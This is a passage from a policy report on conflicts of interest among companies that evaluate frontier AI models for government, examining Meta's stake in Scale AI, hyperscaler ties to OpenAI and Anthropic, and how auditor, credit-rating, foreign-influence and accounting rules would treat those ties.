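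Moody's earns revenue from the companies it rates, much as a hyperscaler earns revenue from a lab that buys its computing. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) found that after Moody's went public, its ratings became more generous than S&P's, especially for the clients that posed the greatest conflict of interest. This supports treating supply revenue as a source of bias even when the supplier owns no shares in the lab.

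### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that money causes the bias. The most polluting industrial plants there must choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years.

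The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements. A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

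Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because those would attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely. Some auditors worked for both groups at once and were more truthful about the plants in the treatment group, so the change did not come from hiring more honest people. These plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

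Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented false reports. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Auditors filed false reports anyway. But some of them charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that part of the problem was plain fraud. A large technology company with a federal contract has far more to lose from fraud than these auditors did.

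The experiment changed four things at once, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. They had some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but they warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

An agency that hires a hyperscaler already chooses and pays the evaluator, as in the Gujarat treatment group. That arrangement largely removed the plant's financial influence over its auditor, though an auditor could still hope for other work. A hyperscaler would keep its shares in the lab and its supply contract no matter who paid for the evaluation.

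The practice of rechecking some of the evaluator's work is easier to copy. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model and see whether the scores agreed. But the agency in Gujarat was checking a number against a fixed legal limit, and most of the dangers that AI evaluators look for have no such limit. A second team could easily find out whether the evaluator had invented a score, but it would be much harder to show that the evaluator had interpreted a true score too leniently.

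### Analysts at investment banks

Stock analysts offer the best evidence on separating evaluators from the rest of the company. Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares, and their analysts publish advice on whether to buy those companies' shares. In 2003, US regulators settled with a group of large banks over biased research. The banks paid fines and had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers.

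*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared recommendations before and after the settlement. It found that bias towards companies with ties to the bank fell substantially at the banks regulators had sanctioned, but it found strong evidence of bias at other banks both before and after.

This is some evidence against GAO's view in *Aetna* that a wall between related businesses is "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity. But the sanctioned banks had just paid heavy fines and knew regulators were watching them, and Corwin and colleagues thought the settlement had made bias riskier. The wall might have done little without the threat of further penalties. A hyperscaler that signed an ordinary conflict plan for one contract would be under much less pressure than those banks were.

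A bank's fees from a company are reasonably similar to a hyperscaler's sales of computing to a lab, but less similar to a shareholding. A bank can lose a client that dislikes its research. An investor has less reason to fear retaliation, because the lab can't take back the shares, but it would still lose money if its report lowered the lab's value.

### Microsoft's brief in support of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department gives some indication of how an investor behaves when the government acts against a lab. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic challenged both designations. A judge in San Francisco struck one down in August, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation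 was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News. Anthropic petitioned against that ruling on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

Microsoft filed a brief in the San Francisco case on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to suspend the designation temporarily and backed Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing invites suspicion because Microsoft had agreed only four months earlier to invest in Anthropic and sell it computing (GeekWire, *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance*). In the brief, Microsoft described its "close business relationship" with Anthropic but did not mention the investment.

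Microsoft's stated reason was that the designation threatened its own military contracts. It had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Defense Department. The department had given itself six months to stop using Claude, but the designation applied to contractors immediately, so Microsoft would have had to redesign products and perhaps renegotiate contracts at once. It asked for relief specifically for existing contracts, including those that used Claude through its products. Washington Technology's *Microsoft takes Anthropic's side in DOD fight* (2026) also emphasised the harm to contractors.

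This explanation fits the facts better than one based on the value of Microsoft's stakes in the two labs. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI and at most about 1% of Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the designation, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI gained even a twentieth of the value that Anthropic lost, the ban would increase the combined value of Microsoft's stakes. Those stakes therefore gave Microsoft a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's promise to buy computing gave Microsoft a reason to help, but the threat to Microsoft's own products was more immediate.

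Others behaved in ways that their financial interests don't explain. Amazon had invested much more in Anthropic than Microsoft had, but had not publicly taken a side when Microsoft filed. Thirty-seven engineers and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed their own brief for Anthropic, although OpenAI stood to gain from the ban. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) asked to file a brief in the Washington case. A company can support a lab in court for many reasons, and its lawyers' arguments are weak evidence of how its engineers would score a model.

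Even so, Microsoft's explanation would not help if the company bid to evaluate Claude for the Defense Department. It would have products that use Claude to protect, just as it has Copilot, which uses OpenAI models. The formula above leaves out the cost of rebuilding those products because it includes only shares in labs and sales to them. An officer would also need to ask which of the bidder's products depend on the model it would test.

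## What happened when Meta bought 49% of an authorised AI evaluator?

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that the US AI Safety Institute had authorised four months earlier to test AI models on its behalf. Meta develops its own models, including the Llama family, so it now owned nearly half of a company that offered to test its rivals' models. The stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive left to run AI at Meta while staying on Scale's board.

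### What the government asked Scale to do

Scale AI sells labelled data, which labs use to train their models, and also tests models. In February 2024 it won a one-year contract with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024). It was to write benchmark tests for military uses of language models, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, and build them into its own testing platform. Scale was thus helping to decide how the department would judge models, which raises the risk of biased ground rules as well as biased scores. If the contract ended on time, it was over before Meta's purchase.

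In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, gave Scale a different role. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf. The institute and Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, would develop the tests together, in areas that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale would then test the models of any developer that volunteered, and the developer could choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

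Scale AI's authority was fairly limited. It couldn't make a developer submit a model, and nothing in the announced terms let it approve or block a release. The company presented the arrangement partly as a way to save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

The legal form of Scale's arrangement matters because the FAR's conflict rules apply to procurement contracts. Scale called it an "agreement" without specifying what kind. NIST's *Announcement* of CAISI's work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computation, names a cooperative research and development agreement. Scale's role would also fit that kind of agreement, since the two sides were developing tests together and the developers were volunteers, but this is only an inference from the announced terms. If Scale had such an agreement, no contracting officer would have had to examine who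 owned the company.

Scale already had close ties to the industry it was going to test. In May 2024, Scale AI (2024) announced a $1 billion funding round whose investors included Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and the venture arms of AMD and Intel. Several labs also bought its data. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*, citing Reuters. Scale therefore had a reason to test its biggest customers leniently even before Meta bought 49% of the company.

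### What Meta bought

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake in Scale AI, according to two sources cited in *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, sources say* (Jaiswal, Hu and Cai, 2025). The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its value a year earlier. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work and took some of Scale's staff with him.

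A Scale spokesperson said Meta would have no voting power, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta*, and RTÉ reported that Meta did not plan to take a board seat. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose a 49% stake to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company. If so, Meta's lawyers designed the deal to avoid the appearance of control under merger law, not with government testing in mind.

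Meta was also a Scale customer, and Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for data. It isn't clear how much of the money Scale kept, because Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* reported that Meta's payment would go to Scale's existing investors as a dividend.

### How Scale's customers reacted

Google, Scale's largest customer, was reportedly planning to cut ties within days, and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but a few days later a spokesperson confirmed that the company was phasing the work out.

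Scale responded that it was still independent and would protect its customers' data. Several longtime clients paused their work anyway, and about a month after the deal Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff, according to Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*.

The customers had reason to worry about secrecy, because a lab that orders training data reveals what it is trying to improve. Jaiswal and colleagues noted that Meta could gain inside knowledge of its rivals' priorities. The government would face the same problem if Scale tested an unreleased model. In contracting terms, this problem is closer to unequal access to information than to impaired objectivity. The customers were buying data, so their departure is weak evidence of whether they thought Scale would score their models unfairly.

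Some of the customers that left Scale may have had other reasons. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that it had begun winding down the work before the deal, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it needed more specialised suppliers. Google may have disliked paying $200 million a year to a company 49% owned by a competitor. Nobody in these reports accused Scale of passing anything to Meta.

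Their reaction is still evidence that a stake without votes can matter. These were well-informed companies, and at least some were evidently not satisfied by Meta's lack of voting rights or Scale's assurances. But a private customer can leave because of a suspicion, while a contracting officer needs hard facts to exclude a bidder and has to give the bidder a chance to answer.

A lab can also protect itself more easily as a customer than as the subject of a government test. Under the 2025 arrangement, a lab that distrusted Scale could decline to use it. But if an agency hired Scale and already had access to the lab's model, the lab might have no say in who tested it.

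### Scale's government work since the purchase

Scale continued to present itself as an evaluator for governments. Four months after the purchase, Scale AI (2025) announced a memorandum of understanding on testing with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) described the company's work with CAISI, partly in the present tense. According to that paper, Scale builds the benchmarks and runs the tests, while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results. Scale said it had done similar work with the UK.

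That account does not make clear whether the February 2025 agreement is still in force. NIST announced new CAISI agreements the same month, but these were directly with developers, and the announcement did not mention Scale. CAISI may still use Scale's tests, or it may have taken over most of the work.

It is also unclear whether any agency reviewed the conflict. Scale mentioned neither a review nor Meta in its May 2026 account. But an agency could have examined Scale's tie to Meta, or asked Scale for safeguards, without publishing anything.

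The omission of Meta is awkward because Scale's main argument in that piece was for independent evaluation. It warned that Washington relies too much on developers to assess their own models, and proposed that outside evaluators design and run the tests. The argument is good, but it would also apply to an evaluator that a developer half owns. Scale did propose that agencies choose which dangers to test for and interpret the findings, which would limit an evaluator's discretion. The evaluator would still have a lot of influence, since whoever writes a benchmark for cyberattacks, for example, decides which attacks it includes.

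Meta's stake in Scale AI appeared unchanged in December 2026. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) described it as a 49% non-voting stake and listed both Meta and the Defense Department among Scale's customers. Wang was both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. Scale had reported more business with the US government that summer, but did not say how much of it was testing.

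Scale's business is also moving away from labelling data. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that Scale's sales of AI applications were on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for leading labs. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among those labs, so Scale's break with them may have been less complete than the 2025 reports suggested.

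The shift makes Scale less dependent on the labs but gives it another interest to declare. If Scale sells an agency an application that runs on a lab's model, it has a reason to report that the model is safe. Scale's incoming finance chief calls the company "model agnostic", meaning customers can use whichever model they like. Being model agnostic would reduce the problem if Scale could switch models cheaply.

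### Does Meta control Scale?

Affiliation under the FAR depends on control, and the best argument that Meta and Scale are not affiliated is that Meta has no votes. Under the voting-share part of the Small Business Administration (SBA) test, Meta's 49% of Scale counts for no more than Google's 13.4% of Anthropic. Scale's choice of chief executive also suggests some independence. In July 2026, Scale AI (2026) announced that its board had appointed Francis deSouza, who came from Google Cloud rather than Meta.

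The argument for affiliation depends mostly on Wang. According to one unnamed person familiar with the terms, cited by Newcomer, Meta was going to transfer its voting rights to him, and he had not had voting control of Scale before. With 49% of the votes, he would need only slightly more than 1% from his own shares to have a majority. Scale's statement that Meta has no voting power is consistent with this, because the votes would belong to Wang.

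Even if Meta's shares have no votes, another shareholder could control the company with a little over 25.5% of its shares, because the 51% that Meta doesn't own would carry all the votes.

Even if Wang controls Scale, that alone doesn't make Scale and Meta affiliates, because Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. The officer would also have to find that Meta controls Wang. Meta employs him and can dismiss him, which must give it some influence, but as a director of Scale he has a legal duty to act in Scale's interests when he votes on its business.

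An officer could settle much of this by asking what would happen to the votes if Wang left Meta. If he would keep them, Meta has permanently given up that voting power, and the case that it controls the evaluator is rather weak. If the votes would return to Meta or go to someone it chose, Meta could gain control of nearly half the votes by firing one employee. An officer would then have good grounds to call the two companies affiliates, even if Meta never did this.

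Meta's purchases from Scale might also create affiliation. The SBA's test for economic dependence fits this case better than it fits the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, because Meta pays the evaluator it invested in. Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, so Meta would have to spend over $700 million a year to reach the test's threshold of 70% of revenue. Google was Scale's largest customer before the deal, with a planned $200 million, and Meta was presumably spending less than that, so it would have had to more than triple its purchases. This is possible for a company that had just paid $14.3 billion, partly for data, but Scale has been adding large customers such as BP and the Mayo Clinic.

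The SBA can also consider all of this together. Meta owns 49% of the evaluator, buys its products and employs its chair. It therefore has more ties than an ordinary investor, and the case for affiliation is stronger than it is for Amazon or Google with Anthropic. The public facts are still probably not enough to establish affiliation, although the voting agreement could easily change that.

### Would the wider definition cover the tie?

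Suppose an agency hired Scale under an ordinary contract to test one of Meta's models. Scale would not want to lose Meta as a customer, and Scale's chair is also in charge of AI at Meta, so he would chair the firm testing his own department's model. Scale wouldn't gain directly if a good report raised Meta's share price, because it owns no part of Meta.

*Greenleaf* supports treating this as a conflict even if the companies are not affiliates. Meta pays Wang, so if he controls Scale's votes, his position is close to that of the contractor's owner in that case, who was receiving money from the company his firm would supervise. Although the reported transfer of votes is a reason to say that Meta doesn't control Scale, it would strengthen the case for a conflict by giving control of Scale to someone who works for Meta.

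Scale could reply that Wang's pay doesn't depend on one test, and that its engineers don't report to him. The first point might persuade an officer if the test was minor, since GAO has dismissed speculative or remote benefits. The second is weaker, because GAO gave little weight to that kind of separation in *Aetna*.

If Scale tested a rival's model instead, Wang would gain less directly from a harsh report, and Scale would risk losing the rival as a customer. The larger danger is that Meta would learn about an unreleased model. This is easier to deal with, because the agency could bar Scale from sharing test results with its board and require Wang to stay out of any decision about the contract.

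An officer could establish most of this without relying on rumours. Scale has confirmed that Wang is chair and that Meta has no votes, and Wang's job at Meta is public. Those facts would probably support a decision to treat the tie as a significant conflict, at least for a test of Meta's own models.

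## How do other fields count financial interests that fall short of control?

Auditors and credit rating agencies cannot own shares in a company they audit or rate, even non-voting shares. If the government applied the same ban to AI evaluators, Microsoft could not test an OpenAI model, Amazon and Google could not test Claude, and Nvidia could test neither. The US review of foreign influence over defence contractors is less strict but covers more kinds of ties, including debts, contracts and revenue. The accounting test of significant influence depends mainly on votes, and it clearly covers only Microsoft among these four companies.

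None of these rules applies to AI testing, so the comparison is by analogy. The technology company corresponds to the auditor, rating agency or defence contractor, and the lab to the client or the foreign interest.

### Auditors

US companies that sell shares to the public must have an independent auditor check their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, defines independence in Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X. Under the general standard in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. The rule then lists specific ties that violate this standard.

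An accounting firm may not have any direct investment, including shares, bonds, notes and options, in a company it audits. There is no minimum, so a firm that kept a single $83 share of Anthropic could not audit Anthropic.

The ban also applies if the client has invested in the accounting firm. If Scale AI were an accounting firm, it could not audit Meta, which owns 49% of it, whether or not Meta controlled Scale's votes. Under the same rule, AMD could not audit OpenAI, because OpenAI holds a warrant, which is an option to buy AMD's shares.

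The firm may not have a direct business relationship with its client, except to provide professional services or to buy the client's products as an ordinary consumer. Microsoft's revenue-sharing deal with OpenAI would almost certainly break this rule, and so would Amazon's resale of Claude. A plain sale of computing is harder to classify. It fits neither exception, so a literal reading would forbid it. But a cloud company could reply that it normally sells computing, just as an accounting firm normally sells audits and tax advice.

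The rule also covers some ties through another company. An auditor may not own shares in an investor that has significant influence over the client if the investor's stake in the client is material, meaning large enough to matter to the investor. An accounting firm that owned Microsoft shares might therefore be unable to audit OpenAI. Under the FAR's affiliate test, owning a few Microsoft shares would not connect an evaluator to OpenAI.

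If an accounting firm breaks the rule, the SEC no longer considers it independent, and the client has to find another auditor. The SEC wrote much of the present rule in 2000, when accounting firms were selling more and more consulting to the companies they audited. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* focuses on auditors' investments in clients, employment ties between auditors and clients, and non-audit services such as consulting.

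The SEC has since relaxed parts of the rule to focus on the ties most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. For loans between auditors and their clients' shareholders, the SEC (2019) replaced a fixed ownership percentage with a test of significant influence. It made a similar change for business relationships in 2020, according to CAQ (2021), an alert from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body.

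The ban on an auditor's own direct investments remained in place after both changes, which suggests it works reasonably well for accounting firms. But those firms don't invest in other companies as a business. A similar ban would require Amazon and Google to give up stakes worth more than $100 billion each.

### Credit rating agencies

Most rating agencies earn their money from the companies whose bonds they rate. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, an agency may accept some of the resulting conflicts if it discloses them and has written policies to manage them. For example, it may charge a company for a rating and also sell it other services. The rule forbids other conflicts outright (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

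A credit rating agency may not issue or maintain a rating at a client's request if that client supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last fiscal year. Revenue from services other than ratings counts too. An agency with $200 million in net revenue that year could rate the bonds of a client that paid it $19 million, but not one that paid $20 million. Each agency must also send the SEC a yearly list of its 20 largest customers and what each one paid.

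The 10% limit, read literally, would not apply when a government agency orders the test, because the lab would not have requested it. The reasoning behind the limit would still apply, because the lab's supplier could lose the lab's spending no matter who orders the report.

The ownership ban is much stricter. An agency may not rate a company if the agency, an analyst who works on the rating, or anyone who approves it directly owns any of the company's securities. But the ban does not cover securities owned by the agency's shareholders, so it would not have applied to the stakes that Berkshire Hathaway, a Moody's shareholder, held in companies that Moody's rated. A hyperscaler could use the same gap by putting its testers in a subsidiary and keeping its shares in the lab with the parent company. The auditor rule avoids this problem by counting a firm's parents and subsidiaries as part of the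 firm.

In 2001, the largest credit rating agencies rated Enron's debt as safe until days before the company went bankrupt. Congress gave the SEC power over rating agencies in 2006. The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (2007) set out which conflicts an agency could manage and which it had to avoid.

The SEC strengthened the rule in December 2009, after the financial crisis. According to the law firm Chapman, the SEC was worried about "ratings shopping", in which a seller of complex securities looks for the agency that will give the best rating. A hired agency now has to list such a product on a protected website, and the seller has to give other agencies the same data. Those agencies can then publish their own ratings, which makes it harder for the hired agency to give a generous rating unnoticed.

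### Foreign influence over defence contractors

A US company needs a clearance before it can work with classified information. Section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes a company ineligible if a foreign interest could direct its management or operations in a way that might expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company can become eligible again by putting effective safeguards in place. A government-wide definition of this kind of foreign influence, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes power that the foreign interest has but doesn't currently use.

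This standard is fairly close to control, but companies have to report much weaker ties so that the government can apply it. They do so on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). A company must report:

- any foreign person who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares
- any foreign company of which it owns 10% or more
- any foreign power over its directors or decisions, used or not
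- contracts and side letters with foreign persons
- debts and other obligations to them, including the stake a lender would get by converting a loan into shares
- any foreign person that supplied 5% or more of its revenue or net income in the last fiscal year, or 15% from all foreign persons together
- managers who also hold positions with a foreign person

The company must attach documents that support its answers, such as shareholder agreements and a list of owners that shows votes separately from equity. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. A contracting officer who wanted to understand a hyperscaler's stake in a lab would need much the same documents.

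A "yes" leads to a review but does not disqualify the company. Jones points out in *FOCI and the SF-328* that a US-owned company with no foreign shareholders can face a review because it has one large foreign customer. A similar form for AI evaluators would therefore cover Oracle, which has no reported stake in OpenAI but may depend on it for a large part of its revenue.

A cleared company must also report when it starts negotiating a merger with a foreign buyer. If AECOM had had a similar duty in the *Turner* case, the Army would have learned about its talks with Ellerbe Becket much earlier.

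The government can require a company to change its loans, find other sources of income or separate the staff who do classified work. If a foreign owner has too much power, the company can transfer the owner's votes to independent US citizens, who must have had no earlier involvement with the company or the owner. Alexandr Wang, who reportedly received Meta's votes in Scale, would fail that condition because he co-founded Scale and works for Meta.

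These remedies are much less useful against biased advice, because a foreign owner that gives up its votes still receives the profits. Google's Anthropic shares already have no votes, but Google would lose money if it reported that Claude was dangerous.

The review exists to stop foreign firms from using a US company to reach classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* lists investment, supplier relationships and overseas production among the ties that may create a risk. Congress decided that checking only companies with clearances was too narrow, so in its defence law for 2020 it told the Department of Defense to check other contractors too.

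The department proposed a rule to do this in May 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026), companies would have to file the form to win most contracts above $5 million, and any company with a fixable problem would have to agree to deal with it within 90 days. Commercial services would be exempt unless a senior official found a security risk, and agencies often buy cloud computing as a commercial service.

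The department estimated that the proposal could affect 37,740 companies, including subcontractors. The form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete, which Jones considers a minimum for companies with real foreign ownership. Even if disclosure took them longer, a handful of very large technology companies should be able to list their ties to AI labs.

### Significant influence in accounting

The accounting standard ASC 323 determines how a US company reports an investment in another company that it can influence but doesn't control. Accountants presume that an investor with 20% or more of the votes has significant influence, and that an investor with less does not. They can set aside either presumption based on other evidence, such as a seat on the board, a role in making policy, large transactions between the two companies, an exchange of managers, or one company's dependence on the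 other's technology.

An investor with significant influence over another company normally uses the equity method and records its share of that company's profits and losses. Before accountants widely adopted this method, an investor often recorded income only when it received a dividend, so one with enough influence over the dividend could choose when its own profits rose.

Because of this test, a company's quarterly results can make its smaller AI stake look like the more important one. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on Anthropic, of which it owns about 1%, and a loss of about $600 million on OpenAI, of which it owns about 25%. The gain and loss figures come from *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, so a rise in the market value of its stake doesn't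 normally appear as a profit.

Amazon and Alphabet have reported large gains from the rising value of Anthropic, so they evidently did not use the equity method for most of their holdings. This doesn't prove that they lacked influence, because the equity method is meant for ordinary shares and close equivalents, and much of what they held before the listing was notes and preferred stock. They now hold Class N shares, which are closer to ordinary shares, so they may have to reconsider whether the method applies.

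### The four ties under each test

In the table, "caught" means that the auditor or rating rule would bar the evaluation, the foreign influence form would require the company to report the tie, or the investor has significant influence under the accounting test. For the 10% revenue limit, the tested lab counts as the client, even though the government would order the test.

| Tie | Auditor rule | Credit rating rule | Foreign influence form | Accounting test |
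|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | **Caught.** Microsoft owns shares and receives part of OpenAI's revenue | **Caught** by the ownership ban. **Not caught** by the 10% limit, at about 7% of revenue last fiscal year | **Caught.** The stake is above 10%, and OpenAI supplies more than 5% of revenue | **Caught.** Microsoft already uses the equity method |
| Google–Anthropic | **Caught.** Non-voting shares count | **Caught** by the ownership ban. **Not caught** by the 10% limit, on minimum payments of about 4% of revenue | **Caught.** The stake is 13.4%, and there are large contracts | **Unclear.** Google has no votes, but Anthropic depends on its chips and money |
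| Amazon–Anthropic | **Caught.** Shares, notes and loans all count | **Caught** by the ownership ban. **Not caught** by the 10% limit, on minimum payments of about 1.5% of revenue | **Caught.** The stake is 14.6%, and Amazon has promised to lend more | **Unclear**, for the same reasons as Google |
| Nvidia–its lab customers | **Caught** for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. **Unclear** for a lab that only buys its chips | **Caught** by the ownership ban for the same three. **Unclear** on the 10% limit | **Caught** by its contracts and guarantees | **Unclear** for labs it part-owns. **Not caught** for a lab that only buys its chips |

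Several of these questions can't be answered because the relevant terms are private. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from each lab. Its stake in OpenAI is probably below the form's 10% threshold, since $30 billion would have bought 6% at the valuation of about $500 billion implied by Microsoft's stake in October 2025. But Nvidia's voting rights and any special rights aren't public.

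Google is close to the form's 5% revenue threshold. Anthropic's minimum payments average about $16.5 billion a year, and 5% of Alphabet's revenue would be roughly $20 billion. Anthropic can spend more than the minimum, so Google may already be over the threshold. Amazon's revenue from supplying Anthropic is far below 5%, but the form's question also covers net income. If a gain on Anthropic's shares counts as income from Anthropic, Amazon would easily pass 5% in 2026.

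The conclusions about Google and Amazon under accounting rules might change if the redacted parts of their contracts were public. A right to take part in Anthropic's decisions on products or spending would be evidence of significant influence, even without voting rights.

### Problems with percentages

The result of a percentage test depends heavily on the denominator. OpenAI supplied about 7% of Microsoft's revenue in the last fiscal year and, as Bishop reported, 11% in the following quarter. It supplied around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis Corden described. The rating rule uses a company's total revenue for the last full fiscal year, so Microsoft would stay below the 10% limit until at least July 2027, even if OpenAI kept paying it $10 billion a quarter.

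Percentage limits are also lenient towards very large companies. A testing firm with $20 million of revenue would reach the 10% limit if a lab paid it $2 million. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, or 5,500 times as much, yet Amazon would be far below the limit. One reasonable argument for this difference is that losing the lab's business might force the small firm to close, but not Amazon. Even so, Amazon would want to keep $11 billion a year.

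Companies can also design deals to stay just below a threshold. The best evidence in AI is a report that Meta bought 49% of Scale, rather than the whole company, to reduce its regulatory risk. Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 14.99%, which suggests someone wanted to keep it below 15%, but none of these four tests has an ownership threshold at 15%, so the cap probably had another purpose. These examples show that investors pay attention to thresholds, but they are weak evidence that anyone designed an AI deal to avoid a conflict-of-interest rule.

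The accounting test would be the easiest to avoid because its main threshold counts only votes. Google could own 40% of a lab in non-voting shares without triggering the presumption of influence. The other signs of influence could still bring such a stake under the test, but the investor and its auditor are the first to judge whether they do.

A company can't avoid a ban on owning any shares by keeping its stake below a set percentage, but it could replace its shares with something else that pays when the lab does well. For example, if Nvidia owned no shares in OpenAI, the rating rule's ownership ban would not cover its guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centres. There is no sign that Nvidia chose a guarantee to avoid an ownership ban.

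### Stakes in a rival

The specific bans on auditors and rating agencies cover ties to the company under examination but largely leave out ties to its competitors. This makes some sense for an audit, since an error in one company's accounts doesn't usually send its customers to another company, but it is a serious gap for AI testing. If Microsoft evaluated Claude, the auditor rule's investment ban would apply to its stake of about 1% in Anthropic but not to its 25% stake in OpenAI, which could gain if Claude failed. The SEC could still object under the general standard, which covers all relevant circumstances.

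The foreign influence form works better here because it covers every foreign person, not just one client. If "lab" replaced "foreign person", Microsoft would have to report its OpenAI stake whichever model it was testing. The 15% question would also cover a supplier's combined revenue from all the labs, which fits a company like Nvidia that supplies several of them.

### What disclosure achieves

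Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and there is some evidence that it may not change behavior much either. The stakes that Moody's two large owners held in companies it rated were public, yet the favoritism that Kedia and colleagues measured went on for years. The SEC's experience is less conclusive. In 2007 it required rating agencies to disclose and manage their conflicts, and two years later it had to strengthen the rule, particularly for complex financial products. But agencies had rated many of the worst of those products before the 2007 rule took effect, so their failures are weak evidence of whether that rule worked.

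A disclosure can also leave out the most important number. Prior (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft published its revenue from OpenAI but not its profit margin on that revenue. Losing all of OpenAI's business would cost Microsoft $2.4 billion a year in profit at a 10% margin and about $12 billion at a 50% margin.

The government also has to check what companies report. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which reviews foreign influence for the Defense Department, told GAO in 2023 that it had the resources for required oversight of only about 25% to 30% of cleared contractors, according to Jones. The form's question about contracts makes this harder, because almost any multinational company would have to answer "yes". Companies can summarise large numbers of minor contracts by country, but they must still identify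 every foreign supplier whose products or services they use in government work.

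## What rule would fit these ties, and who would be left to evaluate?

A rule that fits these ties would treat an evaluator's financial interest in a lab as a conflict even if the evaluator has no control over the lab. But most companies able to test a frontier model have such an interest, so a strict rule would leave few evaluators beyond government staff, federal research centres and perhaps one or two nonprofits.

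OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent of xAI, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline is part of a nonbinding accord with the White House, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). No agency is buying these audits, so the FAR's conflict rules don't apply to them. Unless the government defines "independent auditor", each company can decide which ties its auditor may have.

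### What the bills in Congress require

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under that rule, a verifier's report could be worth far more to a lab's investors than a report to a single agency, whether or not it was biased.

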